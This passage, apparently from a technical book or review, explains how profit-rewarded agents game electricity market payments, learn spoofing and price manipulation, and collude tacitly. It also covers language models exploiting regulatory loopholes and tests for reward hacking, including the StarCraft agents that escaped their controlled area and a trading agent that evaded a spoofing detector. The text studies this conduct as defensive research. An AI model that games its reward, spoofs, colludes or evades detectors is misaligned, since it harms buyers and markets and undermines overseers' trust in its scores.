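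The strategies exploited *make-whole payments*. A plant may be useful to the grid even if the market price doesn't cover the cost of starting it and keeping it at minimum output, so the market operator pays the owner the difference. California's rules at the time allowed owners to register some of these costs at up to twice the estimated amount.

Suppose an old gas plant actually costs $80 per megawatt-hour to run, has a registered cost of $160, and faces a market price of $35. If it offers power at $80, the auction rejects it and it earns nothing. If it offers power at −$30, the auction selects it because the offer is below the market price. The plant then receives $35 from the market and another $125 to cover its registered cost, for a profit of $80 per megawatt-hour. These figures are invented, but some of the subsidiary's bids worked similarly, in that very low offers got plants scheduled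 and compensation followed.

The payment was meant to keep useful plants from losing money, but it depended on whether the software had selected the plant, which was a poor measure of whether the grid needed it. People at the bank found this gap by studying the rules, whereas a learning agent with the same profit reward would only need to try a few negative bids to find it.

### Caps, local prices and contracts

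A cap on offers limits how much a company can gain by raising the price, but it must be high enough to let prices rise in real shortages. US market operators reduce this conflict by targeting individual offers. If a plant faces too little competition and its offer is far above its estimated cost, software can replace the offer with one based on cost. This requires a good cost estimate, which is easier to make for a gas plant than for a battery or a reservoir.

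Caps are less effective against the inc-dec game because the profit comes from a gap between two prices, neither of which has to be high. Van der Holst and colleagues note that capping redispatch bids narrows the gap but doesn't remove the incentive to play the game.

The most direct remedy is to make the day-ahead auction account for grid limits. *Nodal pricing* does this by giving each location its own price. The northern plant in the earlier example would then receive about €20 day-ahead, and buying back at €20 would earn it nothing. Every deregulated US market has adopted this design, partly to stop the game. Europe has found it politically difficult to charge different prices within a country, and Holmberg adds that more zones can make long-term contracts harder to trade and investment riskier. US day-ahead markets also normally ignore voltage limits, so their nodal prices don't reflect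 every grid limit.

Countries can also pay for redispatch at cost, as Germany does. In the example, the plant would pay back the €50 it saved and keep its original €10. A 2019 study that Holmberg cites estimated that paying market prices instead would increase German redispatch volumes by 300–700% because of gaming. But someone again has to know the costs, and when a factory stops production for an hour, perhaps only the factory knows them.

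Better lines and equipment reduce the opportunity for gaming. Italy's costs for relieving congestion and similar problems fell from €1,470 million in 2020 to €63 million in 2022, after it installed new components, made better use of existing lines, improved its forecasts and redrew its price zones. Less congestion also reduced gaming, which lowered congestion further.

van der Holst and colleagues studied contracts that let a local grid operator temporarily limit a customer's connection. In their simulation, an aggregator charges 15,000 electric cars and can schedule extra charging at busy times so that the operator will pay it to stop. Limiting each of its two connections for up to three hours a day reduced the operator's redispatch costs by 24%, or by 31% if the operator anticipated the gaming. The model assumes that both sides know each other's costs and aims, so the results are upper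 bounds.

On one of the two simulated days, gaming raised the aggregator's costs by 16%. The aggregator had scheduled charging at expensive hours, expecting to profit from a fixed redispatch payment of €100 per megawatt-hour, but day-ahead prices were close to €100. The grid operator's costs rose too. Uncertain prices can therefore make gaming unprofitable, but a bidder that tries it anyway can still raise the operator's costs.

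### Trying out a rule on learning agents

Market designers can also learn from an agent that exploits rules for profit, by training it on a proposed rule in simulation and seeing how it makes money. Poplavskaya and colleagues did this for a European reform that lets companies offer balancing energy even if they haven't sold reserve capacity in advance. The extra competition lowered the cost of balancing energy, even with few bidders. But it also reduced the profit that reserve providers could expect from energy. The simulated agents responded by bidding more strategically for capacity, which a test of the energy market alone would not have shown.

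A similar shift happened in Germany's real reserve market after grid operators began in 2018 to choose reserve providers by a combination of their capacity and energy prices instead of by the capacity price alone. Capacity prices jumped and energy prices fell. Both returned to normal soon after the operators dropped the rule in 2019.

Testing market rules with a learning agent can miss loopholes that the agent fails to learn. Zobernig and colleagues also tried a new design in which the operator could use reserved capacity for either balancing or redispatch. The agent earned slightly less than under the original rules, but its strategy stayed the same and prices hardly moved. The researchers suspect that the more complicated market made the remaining loopholes harder to learn. In their first results, on the original four markets, the agent without staged training earned far less than the agent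 with it. A designer who had tested only the weaker agent would have thought the rules safer than they were.

If agents find a loophole, that is strong evidence of a flaw in the market rules, because anyone can check the bids and add up the payments. Finding none is only weak evidence that the rules are sound because, as Wolgast and Nieße point out, several agents learning together are not guaranteed to reach a stable outcome in which none could do better by changing its bids. They also replaced the slow calculation of market results with a neural network, which made training about ten times faster but the agents slightly worse. A designer who uses such a network should recheck any suspicious strategy with the full market model, since the agent may have exploited an error in the network.

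### Rules on manipulation and automated trading

The main European law on electricity market manipulation is REMIT, a regulation the EU strengthened in 2024. It bans orders and trades that give, or are likely to give, misleading signals about supply, demand or price, and those that hold a price at an artificial level without a legitimate reason. Withholding available capacity can count as manipulation. Companies that trade by algorithm must notify regulators, test and monitor their systems, set trading limits, and have controls that keep the systems from breaking the regulation or the marketplace's rules.

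In the United States, FERC's 2006 anti-manipulation rule bans fraud and deceit in connection with wholesale power sales, and a violation requires intent or recklessness. It isn't obvious how this applies to a learned policy that nobody told to deceive. A company that sees its agent collecting payments for power that was never going to be delivered, and leaves it running, would have much more trouble claiming ignorance than one that had tested the agent and stopped it. The European wording depends more on the likely effect of an order, so a company has less room to argue that its algorithm had no intentions.

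Britain has its own rules, under which Ofgem fined the owner of a 1,400-megawatt gas plant £24 million in 2023 over its conduct when the system operator needed the plant to reduce output.

Including such fines in the reward as an expected cost may not deter gaming. Suppose gaming earns €40 on each of 250,000 megawatt-hours a year, or €10 million, and carries a 20% chance of a €24 million fine. The expected fine is €4.8 million, so the agent would still choose to game. If the estimated chance of detection depends on its bids, the agent would also learn to prefer forms of gaming that are harder to detect.

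Restricting the bids is safer. Rules could require the agent to offer all technically available capacity, keep its prices within a documented range around cost, and schedule only output that the plant is likely to deliver. Each restriction needs exceptions. For example, a plant may reasonably offer power below cost for an hour to avoid shutting down and restarting. In doubtful cases, the owner can ask whether the bid would still make sense without the later payment. The plant with costs of €80 that sells at €60 would fail this check, because it profits only if the operator stops it from running.

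In the study by Zhang and colleagues, rewarding the day-ahead bid only for day-ahead profit also removed the incentive for manipulation, but the large aggregator lost nearly half the profit it could have made. The narrower reward works by excluding all later revenue, including revenue from useful services. A battery trained on it may therefore sell its energy too early and have none left when the grid really needs it.

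## Profit as the reward in trading and pricing

The electricity bidders in the previous section profited from flaws in a market operator's payment rules. A trading or pricing program rewarded for profit can learn to make money without such flaws, by exploiting its own influence on prices. A stock-trading program's orders move the price at which it trades next, and the prices a program sets for a shop influence what competitors charge.

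### Why a round trip can pay

*Price impact* is the change in the market price that a trade causes. Buying pushes the price up and selling pushes it down, so a trader who buys shares and then sells them normally gains nothing from having moved the price. Whether this holds depends on how impact grows with order size.

Suppose a trader buys four lots of a share, one lot at a time. The price starts at $100, each order raises it by $1, and each trades at the average of the prices before and after it. The four lots cost $408. The trader then sells all four in a single order. If price impact is proportional to order size, the sale lowers the price by $4, the average sale price is $102, and the trader gets back $408. If impact grows with the square root of order size, the sale lowers the price by only $2. The average sale price is then $103, and the trader makes $4 without knowing anything about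 the company. A trading fee of 50 cents on each lot bought or sold would cancel the profit.

Economists call such a strategy *price manipulation* or *dynamic arbitrage*. It is a round trip that starts and ends with no shares and has a positive expected profit solely because of its price impact. Studies of real markets typically find that the immediate impact of a single trade grows less than proportionally with the trade's size, a relationship that can make such a round trip profitable.

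### A learned pump-and-dump

Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, tested whether a learning agent could find such a strategy from limited data. In their simulated market, an order to buy v shares has two effects:

new market price = old market price + θv^δ + random noise

price paid = old market price + κv

Sales work the same way with the signs reversed. θv^δ is a permanent impact, and κv is an extra cost on the current order only. With δ = 0.1, doubling an order raises its permanent impact by only 7%. The agent trades for 21 steps and must finish with no shares.

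The benchmark is a numerical optimiser that is given the exact market model. It searched from 500 starting points because the problem has many local optima. A simpler benchmark trades at only two speeds, one for buying and one for selling. A more realistic method is given the form of the model but has to estimate θ, δ and κ from past orders. The learning agent trained for 500 episodes and observed only its holding, the time and the price. The table shows the average profit per round trip over 1,000 test runs, in ten-thousandths of a unit of money.

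| Volatility | Full knowledge | Full knowledge, two speeds | Estimated from 500 orders | Estimated from 5,000 orders | Learning agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0168 | 48 | 32 | −5,942 | −4,082 | 11 |
| 0.0030 | 25 | 14 | −2,562 | 1 | 5 |
| 0.0020 | 23 | 13 | −1,071 | 13 | 5 |

At the highest volatility, no method made a profit distinguishable from zero. At the middle level, only the learning agent's profit was significant at the usual 5% threshold. The agent earned on average a fifth as much as the full-knowledge benchmark, but its results varied much less. At the lowest level, the model estimated from 5,000 orders earned more than twice as much as the agent. The paper also describes this model as significantly profitable at the middle level, but its profit there differed significantly from zero in only 5% of repeated trials, as expected by chance.

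Tsaknaki and colleagues derived the highest volatility from the price of Microsoft shares in April 2018. Their positive results therefore come from markets with at most a fifth of that volatility.

The published reward credits the agent with the price of each share it buys instead of charging for it. The paper notes that this makes the agent buy, and that reversing the sign makes it sell first. Because the agent has to end with no shares, 20 steps of buying lead to one large sale at the end, which is a pump-and-dump. By the paper's formula, steady buying followed by a single sale can earn at most about 0.0005, which is what the agent earned. The reward formula may be a misprint. If it isn't, the agent arrived at a profitable pattern partly because it was forced to sell, and the study is weaker evidence of what a true profit reward would teach it.

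A company that trained such an agent on a live market would face another problem, because each of the 500 practice episodes would be an attempt to move the price.

### Spoofing

*Spoofing* means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them, so that other traders see demand or supply that isn't there. *Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) is an early model of spoofing as a learning problem. A trader moves through a small grid of portfolio values, where a lack of trading partners blocks one square. The trader can buy or sell two contracts honestly, or use a manipulative version of each action that moves the obstacle. Because the manipulative actions are built in, the model can show when spoofing is profitable but not whether an agent would invent it.

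*Learning Not to Spoof* (Byrd, 2022) describes a trading agent that could buy at once, place a bid slightly below the market price, refresh that bid, cancel its orders, sell, or do nothing. Each action is lawful on its own. The reward was the profit on each completed trade minus a small fee for every request to the exchange. The simulated market contained 1,010 other traders, ten of which predicted prices from the list of waiting orders.

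The agent learned to spoof: it bought shares, placed bids that made demand look strong, waited for other traders to raise the price, then sold and cancelled the bids. Byrd had first confirmed, with a hand-written spoofer, that this strategy was profitable in this market at the expense of the ten order-watching traders. He had also chosen actions and observations that made spoofing possible, including an observation that indicates whether the market has moved since the last unfilled bid. But the reward favoured spoofing over honest trading only because spoofing earned more.

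### How prices stay high without an agreement

Two sellers can keep prices high without communicating if each expects the other to respond to a price cut with one of its own. Economists call this *tacit collusion*. Suppose each seller earns $100 a day at a high price. A seller that undercuts the other earns $150 that day, but the other then charges low prices for three days, during which each earns $60 a day. With a daily discount factor of 0.95, undercutting gains $50 but leads to later losses worth about $108, so it isn't worthwhile. With a discount factor of 0.35, the later losses are worth only about $21, so undercutting is worthwhile. Economists compare collusive prices with the *Nash price*, the level at which neither seller could earn more in a single round by changing its own price.

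Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether learning programs would find such an arrangement by themselves. Two simulated firms sold similar products and chose from 15 prices in every period. Each used *Q-learning*, which keeps a table with an estimated value for every combination of the last pair of prices and its own next price, 3,375 entries in all. After each period the program updates one entry:

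value ← (1 − α) × value + α × (profit + γ × best value in the next period)

Here α is the learning rate and γ is the discount factor. The programs began by choosing prices at random and gradually switched to the price with the highest estimated value. They had no information about demand, and nobody told them to cooperate.

The researchers measured *profit gain*, which is 0% at the Nash price and 100% if the firms price like a single monopolist. Across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration, the average gain was between 70% and 90%. In a representative setting, it was 85% with two firms, 64% with three and 56% with four.

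To see what kept prices high, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other program typically responded by lowering its own price from 1.78 to about 1.54, and in most cases both returned to their old prices within five to seven periods. The forced cut reduced the first program's discounted profit in more than 95% of cases. When the programs had no memory of past prices, and so couldn't respond to a cut, the profit gain was only slightly higher than the roughly 12% that the coarse price grid could produce by itself.

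### Generators that learn together

Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026) asked whether separate electricity generators would learn to collude in *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*. Four agents sold power on a network with seven connection points, each with its own price. In each round, an agent chose one number, which set how steeply its offer price rose with output. It observed the local prices and its own sales and profit, but not the other agents' offers.

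The agents trained for 100,000 rounds in each of 18 settings, which combined three levels of demand, three patterns of cost and either limited or unlimited power lines. With unlimited lines, most prices were only modestly above the competitive level. With limited lines, they were much higher, especially when demand was high and the plants had similar costs. An overall shortage does not explain these prices, because even the highest demand was only 61% of total capacity.

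High prices could still come from ordinary market power behind a congested line, so Seredyński and Tsaousoglou selected three suspicious cases and forced one agent to pursue its immediate profit. In the two low-demand cases, the other agents temporarily lowered their offers, which hurt the deviating agent, and later raised them again. In the medium-demand case they didn't, and the researchers attribute its high prices to market power alone. They also tested letting every agent in turn switch to its most profitable offer. In the low-demand cases, this was profitable at first but then left the agents generally worse off than before.

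Another of their tests is less convincing. If collusion was keeping prices high, agents with little memory and almost no concern for the future should have bid lower. Their bids didn't fall consistently. The researchers still count the test as evidence of collusion in the low-demand cases, because the agents stopped responding to a forced deviation. But an agent that can't remember a deviation can hardly respond to it, so this result was almost inevitable. The evidence for learned collusion is suggestive in two cases that the researchers had picked out of 18, and even there they think the network accounts for part of the high prices.

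### Prices at German petrol stations

Simulations can't show whether pricing software raises prices in real markets. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied petrol stations in Germany, where such software became widely available in 2017 and stations have to report their prices. Nobody publishes which stations use it, so the researchers looked for sudden changes in how often a station changed its price, how fast it responded to competitors, and how it reacted to oil prices and the weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these measures changed within four weeks. About 20% of stations met this test.

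A station might adopt software because its market is changing anyway. To separate the software's effect from the effect of such changes, the researchers used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software to predict whether a given station would. Another article called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, by two of these researchers, Clark and Ershov (2023), reports that adoption raised margins by roughly 15%. There was no such rise at stations without local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted the software, and were then almost 40% higher than in markets where none had.

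If the software merely predicted demand better, stations without competitors should have benefited too, so the pattern suggests that it weakened competition. Adopters also became more likely to match a competitor's price cut immediately, which makes undercutting less attractive. But the researchers inferred adoption from pricing behaviour and couldn't see whether neighbouring stations had bought the same program. If those stations had, a shared supplier could have coordinated the prices without any learning between independent agents. Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive conduct by the companies involved.

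### Is the learning too slow?

The programs in the experiment by Calvano and colleagues needed 850,000 periods to settle in a typical setting, which is 97 years in a market with hourly prices. The generators' 100,000 rounds would take more than 11 years of hourly auctions, with demand and costs that never change.

Calvano and colleagues acknowledge that the time scale is an open issue but note that prices start to rise much earlier. A company could also train its program in a simulator and then put the finished policy on the market, but its competitors would have trained theirs elsewhere. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs of programs, stopped all learning, and matched programs from different pairs. On a scale where 0 is the Nash price and 1 the monopoly price, the average price fell from 0.67 to 0.13.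 Calvano and colleagues had let re-matched programs continue learning, and the profit gain dropped from 85% to about 20% before partly recovering over tens of thousands of periods. Training in a simulator therefore solves the problem of speed only if the programs that meet on the market also trained together, or if they have a long time to adjust.

The results also depend on the algorithm. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) points out that most of the experiments use Q-learning, although there is no evidence that many companies do. Results also vary with how Q-learning is set up. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso offered the programs 200 prices instead of 15 over the same range, with the same amount of training, the average fell from 0.64 to 0.23. An earlier study they cite found that short-sighted programs priced competitively if they also estimated what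 they would have earned at prices they hadn't charged.

### Punishment or poor exploration

Researchers disagree more fundamentally about why the prices are high. Calvano and colleagues regard the response to a price cut as a learned punishment. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso reproduced that response, then forced one program to raise its price instead. In 960 of the 1,024 pairs, the other program lowered its own price, much as it had after a price cut. In 914 pairs, the two policies led back to the same prices or the same price cycle from every possible starting point, so any disturbance would have ended with a return to high prices.

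They then calculated the most profitable response to each program's fixed policy. A single price cut followed by a return to the old policy lost money in 92% of pairs, as in the original experiment. A plan that anticipated the other program's reactions and kept adjusting earned 17.5% more on average than the learned policy. Undercutting would have been profitable, but the programs had stopped exploring before they learned how to do it. The gain was smaller, 10.4%, in five pairs trained under the original stopping rule.

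This is strong evidence against punishment as the explanation in this environment. It doesn't automatically extend to the generators, which used neural networks. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou let their agents keep improving their offers in turn and found that this eventually lowered profits, but they didn't try a forced price rise or re-match agents from separate training runs.

Other work also finds high prices without threats of punishment. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) describes earlier experiments in which programs with too little memory to punish anyone still reached high prices when their exploration was limited. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023) mentions that programs can also reach high prices by becoming statistically linked as they learn side by side. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that Q-learning firms can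 settle permanently on high prices without punishment, and warns that tests for punishment would miss this.

Buyers pay the same inflated price in either case, but the explanation matters for the remedy. If nothing enforces the high prices, a new competitor or a retrained program may be enough to bring them down, at least until the programs adapt to each other again.

### Language models with a profit goal

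Much of the objection about slow training does not apply to language models. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) explains that these models follow instructions in ordinary language and don't need the long training that makes Q-learning impractical. They may also know about collusion before they set their first price. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), the agents see only their own price, sales and profit in each period, but the paper notes that their training text includes textbook accounts of competition between a few firms.

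Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, tested nine language models as sellers in simulated markets with two and three firms. At least one model kept prices above the Nash level in both. It is less clear whether this would happen in a real market, partly because experiments have usually tested identical or nearly identical agents against each other, as *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* observes. Real competitors may use different models, instructions and data.

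A language model can also raise its score by exploiting loopholes in written rules. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) built 72 simulated rule systems in areas such as finance, healthcare and immigration. They based 32 of them on real regulations, leaving out the changes that authorities later made to close loopholes. One was the US rule on company insiders who trade shares under plans made in advance. The model read the rules and the scoring method and proposed a strategy, and a second model simulated the consequences and calculated a score. Whenever a strategy exploited a loophole, the researchers added a rule against it, so the model had to find another way to score.

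The model rediscovered 61% of the historical loopholes without being prompted to look for them. Repeated sampling from the same model without the extra training found 54%, so most of this ability was there from the start. The model's original training text may have described some of these loopholes. In tests using invented worlds with planted loopholes, about a third of the model's strategies matched none of the planted ones. Nobody carried out those strategies, so they could be new loopholes or plans that wouldn't work.

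Liu and colleagues found that adding a rule for each loophole often blocked only the obvious version of a strategy, and that further training then produced subtler ones.

### What the law covers

Competition law generally prohibits agreements on prices. According to *Learning to Charge More*, high prices set by independent programs that never communicate are generally lawful, and the algorithmic pricing cases in US courts up to 2025 all involved an alleged agreement. In one, sellers of posters on Amazon's marketplace agreed on prices and wrote code to apply them. Existing law was sufficient in that case because the software only carried out the sellers' agreement.

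Shared software is harder to classify. By 2023, plaintiffs in more than 20 US lawsuits had argued that RealPage's pricing software allowed competing landlords to coordinate rents. If a supplier collects data from competitors and advises all of them, a court can treat the supplier as the centre of an agreement. Two companies whose separately bought programs learn to keep prices high would not fit that description. Clark and Ershov wrote in 2023 that a company that decides independently to adopt pricing software would not break competition law in most countries. Germany's Monopolies Commission, which advises the government, had suggested in 2018 that the law might have to change if evidence of algorithmic collusion grew. One option was to make companies prove that their algorithm had not contributed to an infringement.

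Financial law prohibits manipulation by a single trader, but the US ban on spoofing depends on intent. The trader must intend to cancel the order when placing it, and the regulator's guidance excludes merely reckless conduct. Byrd therefore thinks that a program that learns to spoof without its owner's knowledge may not break this rule. The EU's Market Abuse Regulation, like the REMIT rules for energy, also covers orders that are likely to give misleading signals, and it expressly includes algorithmic trading.

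### Writing the ban as a constraint

A constrained Markov decision process needs a cost that the controller can calculate during training. For collusion, the natural cost is the gap between the actual price and the competitive price. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou could calculate it because they had set every generator's costs. A real seller doesn't know its competitors' costs, so it can't work out the competitive price or add the gap to the reward.

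Restricting the seller's behaviour doesn't solve the problem either. A rule against retaliation would have to distinguish it from competition, which is difficult because a petrol station that matches a competitor's price cut within minutes may be competing hard or discouraging future cuts. A limit on the seller's margin over its own costs is easy to calculate, but it would also prevent high prices during a real shortage.

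With spoofing, the difficulty is that the offence lies in the sequence. Buying, bidding, selling and cancelling are all permitted, and the same actions in another order may be harmless. Byrd's solution was to train a neural network to recognise spoofing from 20 consecutive actions, using about 2.6 million simulated sequences. One version then changes the reward for a profitable trade to

profit × (1 − recogniser's score),

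where a score of 1 means certain spoofing. Another makes actions less likely if they would complete a suspicious sequence. With this guidance, the agent stayed profitable and gave up the higher profits from spoofing.

The discount works only if the recogniser is confident enough. If an honest trade earns $100 and spoofing earns $300, spoofing remains the better choice until the recogniser's score for it exceeds two-thirds. The recogniser is also a proxy, since it learned from the hand-written spoofer and might miss other forms of spoofing. Byrd cites a study in which a trading agent learned to avoid a detector by making its orders look like those of an ordinary market maker.

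Designers might withhold the information an agent needs for the unwanted behaviour. In the experiment by Calvano and colleagues, removing agents' memory of past prices nearly eliminated the profit gain. But in a later study that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso describe, programs that remembered only their own last price kept prices high even against programs they had never trained with.

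## Testing for proxy pursuit and limiting optimisation

Byrd could train a network to recognise spoofing because he already knew what spoofing looked like. Most designers have no list of the ways their reward could go wrong, so they have to test for the general pattern: the score keeps rising while something outside the reward gets worse. A practical test has five steps:

1. Choose outcome measures that play no part in training.
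2. Train versions of the controller under increasing optimisation pressure.
3. Plot the proxy and the held-out measures together.
4. Search for policies that score well but behave oddly.
5. Repeat the work in a different simulator.

### Choosing what to measure

A simulator can often calculate quantities that no instrument on the plant measures, such as metal fatigue. For the wind-farm controllers described earlier, good held-out measures would be the load on the tower and the wear on the motors that turn the turbine. For a bidding agent, they might be the total cost to buyers and the amount of power it sells and then buys back.

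A held-out measure must not share the reward's errors, so if the reward uses a soft sensor for purity, the test needs a different source of purity data. Engineers must also not use the measure to choose between controllers. An engineer who trains 50 controllers and keeps the one with the lowest estimated wear has optimised that estimate too, and needs a different measure for the final check.

The warning sign at this stage is that nobody can name a measure that would get worse if the controller were exploiting its reward. The simulator may also leave out the affected quantity, as the greenhouse model left out crop losses from disease, and the later steps can't reveal damage that the simulator doesn't represent.

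### Increasing the optimisation pressure

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, ran early experiments on how optimisation pressure affects reward hacking. They wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulated tasks: steering a few automated cars among human drivers, setting restrictions during an epidemic, giving insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes, and playing the Atari game Riverraid. For each task they trained neural networks of different sizes, the largest between 100 and 10,000 times the size of the smallest, and scored the resulting policies on the true reward.

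| Task | Flaw in the proxy | True reward fell? | Sudden drop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty on acceleration too small | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalty on lane changes too small | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces journey time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed counts only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Too little weight on health | No | No |
| Epidemic | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
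| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid | Added penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Glucose | Health risk replaces cost | Yes | No |

The true reward fell for five of the nine proxies, and for four of them it dropped suddenly at some network size. Pan and colleagues wrote these proxies to study reward hacking, so five in nine is not an estimate of how often ordinary rewards fail.

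One of the sudden drops occurred in a task where an automated car joins a highway. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the cars already on the highway, while larger networks kept the car stopped on the ramp. Stopping scores well because it can raise the average speed. Suppose there are 20 cars, and merging holds them all to 25 metres per second. If one car stops instead and the other 19 drive at 30, the average rises to 28.5, although one car never arrives.

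In the epidemic task, larger networks imposed restrictions before the public could see many infections. This kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low, but it caused political damage that the proxy did not measure.

The glucose result is a failure under some objectives but not others. The larger networks reduced the patient's health risk but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues took the true objective to be the patient's costs, counting $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin. A patient who struggles to pay for insulin might agree with that choice, but many doctors would call the larger networks' treatment better.

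Factors other than network size can also increase optimisation pressure. In Riverraid, the proxy with too little weight on smooth movement looked safe across network sizes, but longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it. In the traffic task, allowing finer control of acceleration lowered the true reward while the proxy reward stayed roughly constant. A test should therefore vary training time, network size, action precision and observation quality separately.

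Some drops were sudden, so good results from weak controllers don't show that a stronger one is safe. An engineer who plans to train a controller for a million steps could also train one version for three million and another with a larger network. If the held-out measures fall sharply in either version, the planned controller may be close to the same failure.

### Reading the plots

The clearest warning of proxy pursuit is a proxy that keeps rising after a held-out measure starts to fall. A sudden jump in the proxy is also worth checking, because it may mean that the controller has learned a different strategy. A flat proxy doesn't rule out a problem, as the traffic result with finer control shows.

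A high correlation between proxy and true reward is also weak evidence of safety. Pan and colleagues calculated the correlation from 30 simulated runs of each policy they examined, and it was positive in most cases, including some where the true reward had fallen.

Laidlaw and colleagues later trained policies on flawed rewards in the same traffic, epidemic and glucose simulators, and all three did worse than a trusted policy. When they reversed the glucose task, making cost the proxy and health the true objective, the policy still failed. The failures are therefore reproducible, but results from the same simulators provide little evidence about other tasks.

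### Searching for good scores from odd behaviour

A sweep can produce dozens of policies. Someone should watch replays of them, starting with those that score highest or differ most from the baseline controller. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of unexpected behaviour by AI systems. In one, researchers training agents to fight battles in the computer game StarCraft II saw the rewards rise as they had hoped. When they looked at the games, they found that the agents had learned to leave the area in which the training software controlled them. The game's built-in AI then took over and fought for them.

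A plant controller with a fallback could learn something similar. If leaving the normal range hands control to the baseline controller while the learned policy still collects the reward, the policy may learn to trigger the fallback. A high score with frequent handovers is therefore a warning sign of this behaviour.

Pan and colleagues also tested automatic detectors that compared a policy's actions with those of a trusted policy in the same states and gave higher scores to policies that differed more. They measured how often a detector scored a random problem policy above a random acceptable one, so guessing gives 50%. A detector based on the average difference reached 89% on one traffic task but only 45% on the epidemic task. One based on the range of differences reached 88% on the epidemic task and 57% on one of the traffic tasks. Every detector scored below 60% on at least one task. A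 large difference is a reason to inspect a policy, but a good new controller also acts differently from the old one.

How many errors engineers find in the reward also depends on where they look. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) studies language models trained with an automated judge, which experts can correct by checking a limited number of outputs. In a simplified setting, suppose 100 bad outputs earn high marks from the judge but together make up only 0.1% of the original model's output. If optimisation is strong enough, about 1,540 samples drawn from around the optimised model, with extra weight on its rarer outputs, are enough to find all 100 with 95% probability. Even 71,000 samples from the original model would very probably miss several.

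For the same reason, checks on a plant's soft sensors and surrogate models should focus on the conditions the optimised controller steers the plant towards, and on rarer conditions nearby, rather than on historical operation.

For language models, there may be earlier signs. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, report a measurement that forecasts reward hacking while visible hacking is still rare. It tracks how well the model can judge whether a task has been done correctly, predict what the evaluator will accept and reason about gaps between the two. It isn't clear that a small network for controlling valves would have comparable abilities to measure.

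### Faults in the simulator

A policy can also score well by exploiting errors in the simulator. Pan and colleagues trained agents to play Riverraid using a proxy that rewarded staying alive without shooting. Some of the agents scored highly by using a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the game clock kept running.

Dharna and colleagues describe agents that played hide-and-seek in a simulated room. Some learned to stand on a box and move it across the floor, because the software let them push themselves even when they weren't touching the ground. Others kept ramps from their opponents by pressing the ramps into a corner at an angle that pushed them through the wall.

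A search program can find similar opportunities in real equipment. In a 2002 experiment, one arranged transistors and switches to produce a steady signal at 25,000 cycles per second. Some of the circuits picked up radio waves from nearby computers instead of generating a signal, so they would probably have failed in another room. They scored well because the test sampled the output for only two milliseconds, and the signal looked stable enough over that time.

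Industrial studies more often discuss the risk than document a case. In *Balancing Specialization and Centralization*, Maus, Atamna and Glasmachers (2025) warn that agents might exploit unforeseen features of a simulation or reward, but they report no such exploit in their simulated waste-sorting plant. A simple rule-based controller outperformed all their learned controllers. A learned controller that can't match simple rules may be too weak to find an exploit, so the lack of reported exploits is little evidence that the simulator is sound. The vinyl acetate study described earlier remains the closest industrial example.

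Repeating the test in a different simulator helps distinguish a faulty simulator from a faulty reward. If the policy's score falls sharply in the second simulator but the baseline's does not, the policy probably relied on some detail of the first simulator. If the policy's score stays high and the held-out measures are still bad, the reward is more likely at fault.

A lower score doesn't prove exploitation. *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that learned controllers can be sensitive to ordinary differences between a model and the real system. *Surrogate Empowered Sim2Real Transfer of Deep Reinforcement Learning for ORC Superheat Control* (2023), a study of a unit that generates power from heat, notes that a large mismatch can make a controller unsafe. To distinguish exploitation from this sensitivity, engineers can correct the suspected detail in the first simulator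 and run the same policy again. If the policy loses most of its advantage, it depended on that detail.

The second simulator should be built independently of the first. Two neural networks trained on the same plant data may share a false optimum, and the policy that exploits it would then score well on both.

### Stopping before the true reward falls

If more optimisation pressure eventually does harm, a designer can stop training early. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives a rule for when to stop. It measures the size of the Goodhart effect by rescaling the true reward so that the worst possible policy scores 0 and the best scores 1, then subtracting the true reward at full pressure from the highest true reward reached at any pressure.

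Karwowski and colleagues ran 30,400 tests in small simulated environments, and the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the tests. They generated many of the environments and all of the rewards at random, so this share isn't an estimate of how often plant controllers will fail.

Their geometric explanation, like the theorem of Skalse and colleagues on unhackable proxies, describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each state. Here, later visits count for less. Each reward defines a direction in the space of these frequencies. After removing directions in which no change of policy can move the frequencies, the angle between the proxy and the true reward measures how much they disagree. At 0°, they rank all policies identically.

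If the angle is below 90°, training on the proxy at first also raises the true reward. But frequencies can't fall below zero, so training eventually reaches a boundary and has to turn along it. Each turn takes training further from the proxy's direction, and after one of them the true reward may start to fall.

Let θ be the largest plausible angle between the two rewards, and φ the angle between the proxy and the current direction of training. The true reward could point as much as θ + φ away from that direction. It can fall only if this total exceeds 90°, which is the same as cos φ < sin θ. Since cos φ is the current rate of proxy gain as a share of the fastest possible rate, the rule is to stop when

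proxy gain per unit of change in the policy < sin θ × fastest possible gain.

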